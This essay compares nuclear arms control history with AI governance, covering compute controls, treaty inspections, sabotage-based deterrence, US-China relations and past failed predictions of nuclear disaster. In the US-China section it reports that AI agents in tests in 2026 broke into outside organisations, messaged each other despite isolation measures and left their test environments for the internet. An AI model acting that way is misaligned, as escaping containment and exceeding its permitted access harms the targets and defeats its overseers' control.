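- The INF Treaty banned the production and flight-testing of a whole class of missiles, but other missiles and aircraft could reach the same targets.
- Nuclear and conventional weapons could replace chemical weapons in most of their roles.
- The five recognised nuclear powers have carried out no acknowledged nuclear test since 1996, which makes new warhead designs harder to develop. But they keep their existing warheads, and the United States at least has computer simulations that do part of the work of testing.
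- In 1922 the main naval powers agreed to scrap dozens of battleships and, with a few exceptions, to build no more for ten years. Battleships were then the chief measure of naval strength. The navies put money into cruisers and aircraft carriers instead, though few admirals in 1922 thought that either could replace a battleship. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits lapsed two years later.

The battleship agreement comes closest to a counterexample, because great powers stopped building the weapon they valued most when they had no accepted replacement for it. However, the agreement limited construction more than invention, and it did not last.

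Emery-Xu and colleagues overstate their case when they add that great powers have not submitted to monitoring as invasive as the IAEA's. Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each had inspectors permanently stationed at one of the other's missile plants, and OPCW inspectors later worked at American and Russian chemical weapons sites.

The strict form of the claim holds, but it is too easy to defend, because once a country has given up a weapon, a critic can nearly always say that the weapon was not very powerful or that something else could have replaced it. Very few weapons have been both powerful and irreplaceable, so the lack of a clear example is weaker evidence than it seems. It is a good reason to doubt that great powers will renounce such a weapon altogether, but a poor reason to doubt that they will limit how many they build or stop testing it, since they have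 done both.

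## Do the lessons carry over to advanced AI?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to give advice about artificial intelligence. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles, preprints and reports, then followed up their references. Each work included had to be mainly about the risks or governance of AI, engage properly with a nuclear case or theory, and make at least one recommendation.

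She sorted the works by the problem they try to solve:

- Some study the first years of nuclear technology, when physicists foresaw the bomb and tried to prevent the worst. Katja Grace, for example, examined Leó Szilárd's campaign to keep research on nuclear fission secret, which had limited or ambiguous success at best.
- Some borrow ideas about strategy, such as arms races and deterrence.
- Many propose international institutions or agreements, and the IAEA is a frequent model.
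- A newer group looks at nuclear power stations instead of bombs, and asks how a country should regulate its own AI companies.

Hatz's main finding is that comparing AI with nuclear weapons can help even where the technologies differ. Nuclear strategists left a precise vocabulary for describing rivalry and stability. It is also useful to know that a policy that worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI. The proposals of 1946 make it easier to discuss drastic ideas today without sounding naive.

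Hatz seems right about this, but her selection rules favoured the conclusion. They excluded writers who dismissed the analogy without examining a nuclear case, and she notes that some strong criticism appeared in magazines, which were not the focus of her search. An analogy can also help researchers think without making success any more likely. The nuclear record justifies optimism about AI only if the causes of that record are available again.

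### Chips in place of uranium

Developers train an AI model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. Researchers call this computing power "compute", and several proposals would control it much as governments control uranium and plutonium. Hatz cites Sastry and colleagues (2024), who point out that chips are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain, whereas data and algorithms are intangible. The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. These companies and their governments have the kind of leverage that nuclear exporters had in the 1970s.

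Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) takes its name and logic from Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Member countries would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely, and together withhold chips and other essential inputs from countries that stayed out. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has proposed a scheme closer to the NPT, in which only countries with strong enough domestic regulation could have powerful chips. This account of his scheme comes from a Russian translation, published in Minval, of an essay that the political scientist Christopher David LaRoche co-wrote for Foreign Affairs in September 2026.

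Both plans offer a country something for joining, unlike export bans such as the United States' restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which began in 2022. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance. They warn, in Hatz's summary, that rivals will not see an AI proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that a club of advanced countries could also widen the gap between its members and everyone else. Many governments make the same complaint about the NPT.

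Chips resemble bomb material in some respects, but trained models hardly resemble it at all.

| | Bomb material | Advanced chips | A trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a country gets more | years of enrichment or reactor work | purchases from a few suppliers | copying a file |
| How outsiders might find it | radiation, and the plants that make it | sales records, and the power that data centres draw | spies and leaks |
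| How much is dangerous | enough for one bomb, such as 8 kg of plutonium | tens of thousands to train a leading model, far fewer to run one | one copy |
| How long it stays useful | centuries, in the case of uranium | a few years | months to a few years |

Sastry and colleagues accept that the comparison has limits. Chips give off no radiation, so they are harder to detect than uranium, and nothing in nuclear history is quite like publishing a model's weights.

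A treaty based on compute would also have to keep changing. Suppose it covers every training run above a fixed size, and better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability each year. After five years, a run one thirty-second of that size would produce an equally capable model, and after ten years, about one-thousandth would be enough. The limit would have to fall each year, and the treaty would gradually cover more companies and more harmless work. Nuclear inspectors never had this problem, because the amount of plutonium needed for an explosion is set by physics and has barely changed since 1945.

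### Inspectors in data centres

Many prominent people have suggested an IAEA for AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* mentions Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has made the same proposal, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). Rim Country Gazette's *The Nuclear Threat Is Roaring Back, Thanks to Donald Trump* (2026) reports that Ro Khanna, an American congressman, has called for an AI treaty with inspections modelled on the nuclear agreements. Most of the scholars in Hatz's review who discuss the idea stress its limits, including the IAEA's trouble with enforcement and the difficulty of monitoring software that changes quickly.

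Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more optimistic, with conditions. He reviewed the inspection systems for non-proliferation treaties, American-Soviet weapons limits, and test bans. The strongest system of each kind has had no known major failure, but weaker predecessors failed, including the IAEA's in Iraq before 1991.

He then asks how inspectors could check a rule about training large models, such as a rule that training must stop if a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks reaches an agreed score. His answer relies on mechanisms built into the chips, which the researcher Yonadav Shavit has worked out in more detail. In Shavit's scheme, each chip occasionally saves a record of the weights it is working on. Inspectors examine a sample of chips and check whether the records match the developer's account of what it trained. They also need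 to know where the chips are, so that nobody can train a forbidden model in a secret data centre.

Baker sees three main obstacles and finds a nuclear precedent for overcoming each:

- Companies and governments would fear for their secrets. But nearly all countries agreed to disclose their nuclear energy sites, and the superpowers even told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were.
- Inspections would cost money and interrupt work. His rough calculations put the direct cost at or below what countries already accept under the non-proliferation treaties.
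- Nobody has done this before, and few officials have the legal powers. The strong nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. IAEA inspectors began with research reactors, and the superpowers tried out inspections on medium-range missiles before applying them to long-range ones.

Baker concludes that with enough preparation, and a lot is needed, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors managed. Engineers would have to develop a secure and affordable way to inspect chips without exposing what they are computing, and governments would have to set up an incomplete inspection system early, with powers they could extend later. Baker also thinks governments are likely to tolerate less expense and intrusion for AI, because they worry about it less than they did about nuclear war.

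The record he relies on is weaker evidence than it seems. It includes only a few known attempts at serious violation under the strong systems, and it would omit any violation that nobody discovered. Detecting a violation didn't always save the treaty, either. American intelligence detected Russia's banned missile, but the INF Treaty still collapsed.

Governments can also fail to agree on inspections even when their positions are close. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), a set of warnings for AI, starts with the test-ban talks of early 1963. The United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year, and the Soviet Union offered three. They could not settle the difference, so they left underground tests out of the treaty. An AI agreement might likewise cover what inspectors can easily count, such as chips in large data centres, and leave out what worries people most.

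### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a way to restrain an AI race without any agreement. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI company Scale AI. They expect that no great power would let a rival be the only one to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual work. A threatened country could start with spying, then sabotage the rival's training runs, and finally attack its power stations or bomb its data centres. If both sides know this, neither should rush to build superintelligence. The paper calls this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction.

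The new scheme is less like mutual assured destruction than its name suggests. Under mutual assured destruction, a country retaliates after an attack, so everyone can recognise when to act. Under the new scheme, it has to strike before the danger arrives, based on its own judgement of how far its rival has got. The nearest nuclear precedent is Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's reactor. Iraq responded with a larger, secret programme. A government that expected sabotage would have good reason to bury its data centres or spread the work across many sites.

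Hatz also cites Baum and colleagues (2022), who suggest that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. Such threats would deter the attacks that Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on. Both arguments draw correctly on Cold War theory, so a government can't use the theory alone to decide which threat to make.

### Where AI is unlike the bomb

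Critics most often object that software is easy to copy. According to the essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, other countries are likely to notice nuclear equipment crossing a border, but little can stop an openly released AI model from spreading. A model that its developer keeps secret may also leak. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose study of the Manhattan Project Hatz reviews, found that Soviet spies defeated the project's security. He expects important ideas about AI to leak even from a laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos.

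Defenders of chip controls can reply that a stolen model still needs chips to run. A government that stole one but had few chips could not put a million copies to work on weapons research. This reply is good when the worry is a rival state, but much weaker when the worry is a small group that needs only a few good answers about how to make a pathogen. Limits on chips are therefore better suited to an agreement between great powers about the largest training runs than to preventing terrorism.

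Another objection is that AI offers no obvious place to draw a line. A country either has a working bomb or doesn't, whereas AI models improve by degrees. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in AI Frontiers that AI is not itself a weapon and has no counterpart to plutonium, although compute comes closest. But a line doesn't have to mark a natural boundary, as long as it is easy to check. Negotiators have often drawn somewhat arbitrary lines and kept to them. The INF Treaty, for example, allowed a missile with a range of 490 kilometres but banned one with a range of 510.

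Gradual progress in AI makes it harder to decide what to ban, but the bigger problem is that each improvement is valuable. A superpower with 10,000 warheads gained almost nothing from another one, but a better model may bring in more money and make an army more effective, so accepting a limit means giving up more. On the other hand, a small violation brings the cheat only a small gain. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* considers the opposite possibility, that superintelligence will change the world as suddenly as the first atomic test did. There would then be a clear line, but the reward for secretly crossing it would be enormous. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a larger reward for cheating calls for much stricter inspection, so any ban would be harder to enforce.

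The Foreign Affairs essay objects that private companies with strong commercial motives lead the field and move faster than governments can regulate them. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares their chief executives with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. A chief executive who releases a model doesn't kill anyone directly, but other people may later use it to do great harm. She quotes the Foreign Affairs essay's remark that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a capability.

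Private ownership does not rule out a treaty. The chemical industry is private too, and its companies helped write the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention. AI may be simpler in one respect, since only a handful of companies train the most capable models. But chemical companies had very little nerve gas business to lose, whereas limits on advanced AI would restrict the main product of some of the world's most valuable companies. These companies would have far more reason to lobby against a treaty or for a weaker one.

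Critics add that no line separates civilian AI from military AI. Nuclear technology had much the same problem, but its inspectors learned little about the rest of a country's defences, whereas a data centre may hold machines that serve banks, hospitals and the army. Baker's case therefore depends on finding ways to inspect chips without reading their contents. Hickey, another scholar in Hatz's review, draws on the INF Treaty to argue that engineers should make permitted systems easier to tell from forbidden ones before negotiations begin.

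Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian account of the Foreign Affairs essay, also reports its argument that AI has had no Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. But Hiroshima did not produce an agreement in 1946, and it was too far in the past to explain the one reached in 1968. Governments also banned biological weapons without a biological catastrophe to prompt them, though the ban did not include inspections. A disaster may make governments consider radical plans for a while, but negotiators still need a plan that both sides can accept.

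The difference with the least precedent is that the owner of an advanced AI system may not be able to control it. As the Rim Country Gazette puts it, "the missiles were never going to launch themselves". Treaties and deterrence work by influencing the owners of weapons, and a government cannot keep a promise about a system that its owner does not control. The most relevant nuclear experience is the history of accidents and false alarms, which was never very reassuring and includes Sagan's finding that safety measures can cause failures of their own.

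### Are Washington and Beijing vulnerable in the same way?

Boudreaux and his colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in stopping the spread of the bomb. According to Hatz, they think a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability in AI would mean and why restraint would benefit them.

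This account of the 1960s is plausible but incomplete. Mutual vulnerability made the superpowers careful with each other, but they wrote a treaty only because they were worried about other countries' bombs.

The United States and China are not yet vulnerable to each other's AI in the way that the superpowers were to each other's missiles. Each could use AI to damage the other's computer networks, but neither can be sure of ruining the other within hours. Both do, however, face the problem of AI systems that escape their developers' control. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported the next month that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages despite measures meant to isolate them, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed that its models had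 breached three organisations during badly configured tests that summer. According to the Foreign Affairs essay, Google and Meta also reported that models had left their test environments and reached the internet without permission.

LaRoche and his co-author think these incidents alarmed Washington but will not keep up political pressure for long, because they did no large-scale damage and were remote from most people's lives. They also differ from the threat that restrained the superpowers. An American company's agents attacked another company, which gave the American government a reason to want safer American companies. The incidents gave it a reason to bargain with China only if it believes Chinese companies could have similar accidents with worse results.

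Some company leaders have asked for a slower pace. In September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman said he agreed. Trump did not agree. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth quotes him as saying "Whoever wins AI wins". Kluth thinks Trump sees no reason to slow down because he believes the United States is narrowly ahead. He also thinks China cannot ease off while it is behind.

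Kluth compares the race to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players would both do better by cooperating but each is tempted to betray the other. In one version, each country gets 3 points a year if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In any single year, each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does.

Repetition can change this. If cheating leads to a race in every later year, the cheater gains 2 now (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 every year afterwards (1 instead of 3). A government therefore does at least as well by holding back if it cares about all the later years together at least as much as this one, and if the other side will notice cheating. Kluth believes that repetition helped produce stability during the Cold War. But future losses won't deter a government that expects one year's lead to settle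 the contest for good. Trump's remark about winning is therefore dangerous whether or not it is true.

Kluth finds the game of chicken a better fit, because AI is changing too fast for stable habits to form. In chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and a driver who swerves loses unless the other does too. The economist Thomas Schelling described two enemies with matches in a room full of petrol, where each can raise the risk of a fire that neither wants. In a model by Stafford and colleagues, which Hatz describes, competition is also particularly dangerous when the competitors are closely matched. Spending on safety can sometimes add to the risk in this model, by encouraging developers to release less mature systems sooner.

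Some American sceptics do not believe China would keep an agreement. An article from the National Institute for Public Policy claims that Beijing favours AI arms control because it is behind in important areas and intends to cheat while the United States complies, as the article says the Soviets did. The Soviet record partly supports the comparison. Moscow violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, on an enormous scale, but it destroyed the missiles banned by the INF Treaty, which provided for inspections. If China would cheat, that is a strong reason not to sign an AI treaty that nobody can verify, and a reason to work on verification. Being behind is also a normal reason to want limits and doesn't prove bad faith.

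The United States and China have agreed on small things. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in decisions to launch nuclear weapons (Shanahan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). Neither leader had to give up anything he wanted, and neither country can check whether the other complies. After Xi met Trump in September 2026, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel and the talks do not limit what either country does, and they are closer to the hotline of 1963 than to the NPT.

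An agreement between the United States and China based on the same motives as the NPT would start by limiting other people's access to AI. Neither government wants terrorists or criminals to have a model that can design a pathogen or shut down a power grid. The two could agree to keep such models off the open internet without settling which of them is ahead. This would still be difficult, since companies in both countries publish the weights of capable models and gain customers by doing so. But the two governments would be restraining others more than themselves, which is roughly what the superpowers accepted in the 1960s.

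Scientists and companies may also be able to share safety methods, as American experts did with Soviet, Russian and Chinese counterparts. Jeffrey Ding studied those exchanges, including the failures, because some people have proposed an AI equivalent of the coded locks on nuclear weapons. According to Hatz, Ding found that sharing complex safety technology takes close cooperation and a good deal of trust, since each side risks revealing how its own systems work. Researchers could share a simple method in a published paper, but not one that depends on the details of a secret model.

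### Rules at home

Domestic regulation needs no consent from a rival. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, as they think it was with nuclear weapons. The works on nuclear power in Hatz's review suggest what this might involve. The burden of proof would be on developers, who would have to show that certain risks were below a set level before going ahead. An outside regulator with technical staff would audit them, and they would report accidents and near misses of types agreed in advance. The law could also make operators liable for disasters and require them to carry insurance.

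These works are among the most optimistic in the review, and their proposals avoid several of the objections to a treaty. A government can inspect companies on its own territory without worrying that a rival's inspectors will learn its secrets. It also must be able to do this before it can join a scheme like Belfield's or O'Keefe's, because both depend on members regulating their own companies.

Fear of losing a race has the opposite effect, and nuclear history can add to it. Gibbons notes that in 2024 a commission advising the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, has called the current race "Manhattan Project 2". Officials who take the wartime bomb project as their model will see regulation as a delay, while those who start with the NPT will see it as preparation. Hatz is right that the analogy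 makes bold proposals easier to discuss, but that includes proposals to race, which are among the boldest.

### Twenty-five years from Hiroshima to the NPT

The NPT came into force 24 years and seven months after the bombing of Hiroshima. If an AI treaty took as long after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, it would come into force in June 2047. By 1970 the superpowers had gone from a handful of bombs to more than 30,000 warheads, so the nuclear treaty came far too late to prevent an arms race between them. It could still limit the number of nuclear states, because building a bomb remained difficult for most countries.

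Drafting caused little of the delay. The IAEA opened less than four years after Eisenhower proposed it, the hotline came eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and the NPT entered into force two and a half years after the superpowers submitted identical drafts. Governments can act fairly quickly once they want the same thing, but the superpowers took most of two decades to want the same thing about the spread of the bomb.

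Nuclear negotiators could take so long partly because the technology stayed recognisable. In 1968 they were still concerned with the uranium and plutonium that the Acheson-Lilienthal committee had studied in 1946. AI researchers cannot count on the same continuity. Hatz observes that early studies mostly compared AI with the nuclear world of the 1940s, while recent ones use the IAEA, the NPT and later arms treaties. She suspects that the most relevant comparison may change faster than scholars can publish.

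Ord rejects plans to postpone most safety research until just before powerful AI arrives, because rivals would probably be close behind any leader. Baker likewise advises against postponing work on inspection. The IAEA had existed for nearly 13 years when the NPT came into force, so it had a staff, a legal basis and some experience. If the United States and China suddenly change their minds about AI, as the Soviet Union did about inspectors in 1987, they will be able to agree only on measures that someone already knows how to verify.

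## What should we learn from predictions of disaster that failed?

Many well-informed people expected a nuclear catastrophe after 1945, and some gave dates. In 1960 the British novelist and former scientist C. P. Snow considered what would happen if the superpowers failed to agree on ending nuclear tests, their arms race accelerated and other countries joined in. He warned in *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, "Within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off," and called this a certainty. No bomb went off in war or by accident in those ten years, or in the 56 years since.

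The political scientist John Mueller has collected such forecasts. Most of those in the table appear in his *Atomic Obsession* (2010), and Bertrand Russell's appears in Mueller's later essay *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter*, which the Cato Institute hosts.

| Year | Forecaster | What he expected | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | Bertrand Russell | by 2000, "the end of human life", a return to barbarism or a single world government | "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs" |
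| 1960 | C. P. Snow | nuclear explosions within ten years | no test agreement, a faster arms race, more nuclear states |
| about 1960 | Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist | a cataclysm before 2000, perhaps before 1965 | unless people thought harder about strategy |
| 1979 | Hans Morgenthau, a scholar of international relations | a nuclear world war | none; he thought nothing could prevent it |
| 1981 | a speaker at a physicians' congress | "The world is moving inexorably toward the use of nuclear weapons" | none |

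Three of the five came with a condition, as Kennedy's forecast of the bomb's spread did, so they were partly warnings. Retellings often leave out the condition. Mueller reports Snow's certainty without the "if" in his preface and a later essay, though he includes it in a chapter of the book. Snow's condition was about half met. The superpowers signed a partial test ban in 1963 but kept building weapons, and China had the bomb by 1964 but few other countries followed.

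### The case for discounting alarm

Mueller writes in the Cato Institute essay that "either we are the luckiest people in history or the risks have been overstated." He thinks people were frightened for reasons that had little to do with the weapons. An index of American magazines lists more than 400 articles a year on nuclear topics from 1961 to 1963, about 120 in 1967, an average of 71 a year in the mid-1970s and 665 in 1983. The arsenals grew even when coverage fell. He argues that public fear followed the political mood between Washington and Moscow, and that Soviet leaders never wanted a major war. He puts the cost of the mistake at between $5.5 trillion and $10 trillion for the American arsenal alone. He also holds that wars and sanctions against would-be nuclear states have killed far more people than nuclear explosions have.

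In an essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, Steven Pinker counts nuclear war and climate change as real threats that are nowhere near solved. He said much the same a year later in *A Response from Steve Pinker to Salon's Hit Piece on Enlightenment Now* (Pinker, 2019). But he wants to discount the growing list of more speculative dangers, such as destruction by artificial intelligence. He argues that people judge a disaster likely if they can picture it easily, and that commentators who predict one look serious while calmer ones look naive.

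He also thinks false alarms do harm. In his account, a mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles set off the arms race of the 1960s, and fear of an Iraqi bomb helped justify the 2003 invasion. People can worry about only so much, so exotic dangers take attention from real ones.

The gloomy forecasts continued after the Cold War ended in 1991. Fettweis (2019), in *Pessimism and Nostalgia in the Second Nuclear Age*, notes that experts who had been calm about earlier nuclear dangers then came to expect proliferation, regional wars and catastrophic terrorism.

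Some of these forecasters were plainly wrong. If Snow's "certainty" means at least a 95 per cent chance within ten years, it implies a yearly risk of about 26 per cent, and the chance of avoiding disaster for 77 years would be about one in ten billion. But a yearly risk of 1 per cent, which is still alarming over a century, would give the world a nearly even chance of avoiding disaster for that long, so our survival would not require extraordinary luck. Mueller's either-or leaves out this middle range, where most of the serious disagreement is.

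A record of false alarms should still change how much a new warning counts. Suppose that a danger has a 5 per cent chance of being real, and that experts would raise the alarm 90 per cent of the time if it were real and 60 per cent of the time if it were not. Hearing the alarm should raise the estimate to about 7 per cent. If experts were equally likely to raise the alarm either way, the estimate should stay at 5 per cent. A history of false alarms can therefore make the next one nearly worthless as evidence, but it gives no reason to lower the estimate one would have made without the alarm. That estimate has to come from studying the danger itself.

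Pinker does try to do this for AI. One of his arguments is that nobody clever enough to build an all-powerful system would be foolish enough to give it control without testing it. This argument has looked less reassuring since the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

### Three ways for a warning to fail

A predicted disaster may fail to happen because the danger was smaller than the forecaster thought, because the danger was real but people were lucky, or because people acted on the warning. Each explanation needs different evidence to support it.

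If the danger was overstated, Soviet-bloc archives should show little interest in war, and they largely do. Mueller cites the historian Vojtech Mastny, who found that the Warsaw Pact's war plans all assumed that NATO would attack first, and the diplomat George Kennan, who wrote in 1987 that he had never believed Soviet leaders wanted to overrun western Europe. This is good evidence against a planned attack. However, Snow had expected bombs to go off through "accident, or folly, or madness", which could happen without a plan.

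In any case, Kennan only partly supports Mueller's argument. In a speech in the early 1980s, quoted by Humphry (1982), he said that governments were piling up weapons "like lemmings heading for the sea". He evidently thought that the Soviet Union would not choose war but that the weapons were still terrifying.

The evidence for luck is the near misses. Palladium's *New Optimism Ignores Our Potential for Catastrophe* argues that anyone who judges progress only by what happened will miss the disasters that nearly happened. This is right in principle and close to Pelopidas's view of luck, but the main example is weak. It describes the officers of B-59 voting on whether to launch a nuclear weapon at Florida, which matches neither of the main accounts of that day.

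The self-defeating warning is the hardest of the three to test, because the disaster doesn't happen whether the warning was false or successful. One test is to compare people who acted on the warning with people who ignored it. In the 1990s programmers warned that older computers would fail when the year 2000 began, and the world spent about $100 billion on repairs. Pinker points out that many countries and small businesses did nothing and had no trouble, which suggests that the alarm was exaggerated. However, a US Senate report concluded that the repairs had averted a crisis, though they cost perhaps 30 per cent more than necessary. Another test is to compare conditions before and after people acted. Scientists could measure the damage to the ozone layer before governments restricted the chemicals responsible, and its recovery afterwards. Neither test is possible for nuclear war. There is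 no second world that ignored the warnings, so historians have to trace whether particular warnings influenced particular decisions.

### Did the campaigns change policy?

The campaign against nuclear testing has one of the better claims to have helped prevent the harm it predicted. American tests in 1954 spread radioactive ash over seven thousand square miles of the Pacific and poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Radioactive rain fell on Chicago the next year, and strontium-90 began to appear in wheat and milk in 1959 (Boyer, *From Activism to Apathy*, 1984). The chemist Linus Pauling and other scientists warned of leukaemia, bone cancer and genetic damage. In 1958 Pauling gave the United Nations a petition against testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists. He thought that scientists had "a special responsibility" because nuclear war was so much a matter of science (*Out of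 the Nuclear Shadow*, 2015).

The 1963 treaty banned the tests that caused most of the fallout. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, later gave campaigners such as Pauling more credit for it than he gave the government's arms-control officials. One campaigner, the magazine editor Norman Cousins, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev. But both governments also wanted the treaty because of Germany, and the dispute over inspections would have kept underground tests out of it anyway. The campaign probably mattered most by making the treaty popular enough for the Senate to approve it, which it did by 80 votes to 19.

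The protests of the early 1980s were larger. Perhaps a million people marched in New York in June 1982. Mueller says the protests changed neither NATO's decision to put new missiles in Europe nor Reagan's determination to carry it out, and the missiles did arrive. However, the demonstrations in Europe helped persuade Reagan in 1981 to propose eliminating medium-range missiles, and his proposal later became the basis of the INF Treaty.

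Reagan's own words are mixed evidence of whether warnings about nuclear war influenced him. In April 1982, as an American campaign to freeze nuclear arsenals spread, he said on the radio that nuclear war must never be fought and told protesters, "I'm with you." By the end of the year he was claiming that foreign agents had helped to create the movement. Robert McFarlane, who became his national security adviser, later recalled that the White House took the freeze seriously as a threat to its weapons programme and to Reagan's re-election. The campaign therefore had influence, but of an ordinary political kind. Reagan seems to have been more affected by *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas that 100 million Americans watched in November 1983. He saw it before it was broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". He also took it as a reason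 to keep a strong deterrent.

The nuclear winter studies had some effect even though the first one was probably too bleak. In December 1983 five American scientists, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, calculated that smoke from burning cities could block the sun and freeze the interiors of continents for months. By 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider had used a more realistic model and found much milder cooling, though still enough to threaten harvests. Some later models have predicted cooling closer to the original estimate. Reagan brought up nuclear winter in a newspaper interview in February 1985 and compared it with a volcanic eruption that had once caused snow in July. Gorbachev said in 2000 that knowing about nuclear winter had been "a great stimulus to us" to act.

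Gorbachev's remark is the most direct testimony that a scientific warning moved a leader, but he made it long afterwards, and it credits him with a noble motive. In 1986 he told the Politburo instead that a new arms race would be too expensive. The Pentagon accepted that nuclear winter was possible and presented it as another argument for missile defence. Both governments could interpret the finding to support what they already wanted.

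No one can show that any of these campaigns prevented a war, but they did affect which agreements leaders proposed and how easily leaders could get them approved. The Nunn-Lugar programme may be a clearer case of a warning that worked, since Congress acted on the warning and, as far as anyone knows, the feared thefts of warheads did not happen. Even Mueller praises the programme, according to *Notes on ‘Atomic Obsession’ (2009)*, an online review. The reviewer guesses that Mueller somewhat underrates such efforts but is closer to the truth than the people who run them tend to be.

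### Complacency and fatalism

Optimism about an outcome is different from the hope that motivates people to act, because their reason to act depends on how much difference acting would make. Someone who thinks an effort would raise the chance of success from 20 to 30 per cent has a good reason to help, while someone who thinks success is 90 per cent likely whatever anyone does has none, despite the more optimistic forecast. The economist Paul Romer similarly distinguishes complacent optimism, like that of a child waiting for presents, from conditional optimism, like that of a child who wants a treehouse and sees that it can be built with some wood and the help of friends.

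The complacent person and the fatalist make opposite forecasts, but neither acts to prevent disaster. If Gorbachev's advisers had believed Morgenthau's claim that nothing could prevent a third world war, they would have had a reason not to bother untying the arms package in 1987. Pinker worries that fatalism affects the public in this way. He cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, in which most of those who expected their way of life to end within a century agreed that people should concentrate on looking after themselves and those they love. The survey does not show that the pessimism caused the selfishness, but his concern is reasonable.

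His critics think complacency is the greater danger. Eric Chivian, who co-founded the international physicians' movement against nuclear war, replied that people who do not recognise a danger will never find the means or the will to prevent it (Chivian (2018)). Liberties' *Against Nuclear Stoicism, or the Wisdom of Fear* argues that the world has got used to nuclear weapons as people get used to the chance of being run over by a car. A success story could make this worse, because people who hear that the Cold War ended well may conclude that such things generally do, and stop paying for inspectors and hotlines.

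After the test ban, nuclear explosions went underground and most of the public stopped thinking about them. Boyer calls the years from 1963 to 1980 a slide from activism to apathy, and the Soviet arsenal grew about sevenfold in that time. Ord (2020) draws a more hopeful lesson in *The precipice*, where he regards the Cold War as proof that a threat to humanity's existence can rouse concern "from the elite to the grass roots". Polls from the mid-1980s support this, with between 20 and 37 per cent of Americans naming nuclear war as the country's most important problem. But Ord adds that the conversation faded after the Cold War ended.

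Ord has shown that mass concern is possible, but the timing of arms control agreements raises doubts about how much it is needed. Governments concluded the NPT, the ABM Treaty and the first limits on missile launchers during the years Boyer describes as apathetic. The talks on medium-range missiles collapsed in 1983, when fear was near its height. It seems that officials can stay worried when the public is not, and that public fear helps little when the two governments are not ready to reach an agreement. The fall in attention after 1963 is good evidence that success breeds complacency, but weaker evidence that complacency made the world more dangerous.

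### Does fear or hope make people act?

Researchers have done many studies of frightening messages in general, mostly about health. A well-known 1953 experiment found that a mild talk about dental hygiene changed pupils' habits more than an alarming one, and for years textbooks taught that too much fear paralyses people. Most later research has contradicted this. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled studies of more than 27,000 people and found that frightening messages had a modest positive effect, which was larger when the messages also told people what they could do.

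Evidence about nuclear war is thin. McClenney and colleagues ran three studies. In the first, watching a film about nuclear war had no significant effect on people's psychological responses to the threat. The second compared frightening material with plain information and with messages meant to convince people that they could make a difference. Men who got the frightening material were less likely to take action than men who got either alternative, while women who got it were more likely to act. The third used statistical modelling and found that attitudes led to action through people's intentions. The difference between men and women comes from a single experiment and may not hold elsewhere, and there is no clear way for campaigners to apply it to a mixed audience.

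Experiments like these also measure individuals over a short time, so they cannot detect slow effects on a whole society. An essay on the history site Bunk discusses the objection, first made about climate change, that these slow social effects are the ones that matter, and that a society might go through a period of fear and paralysis before it acts together.

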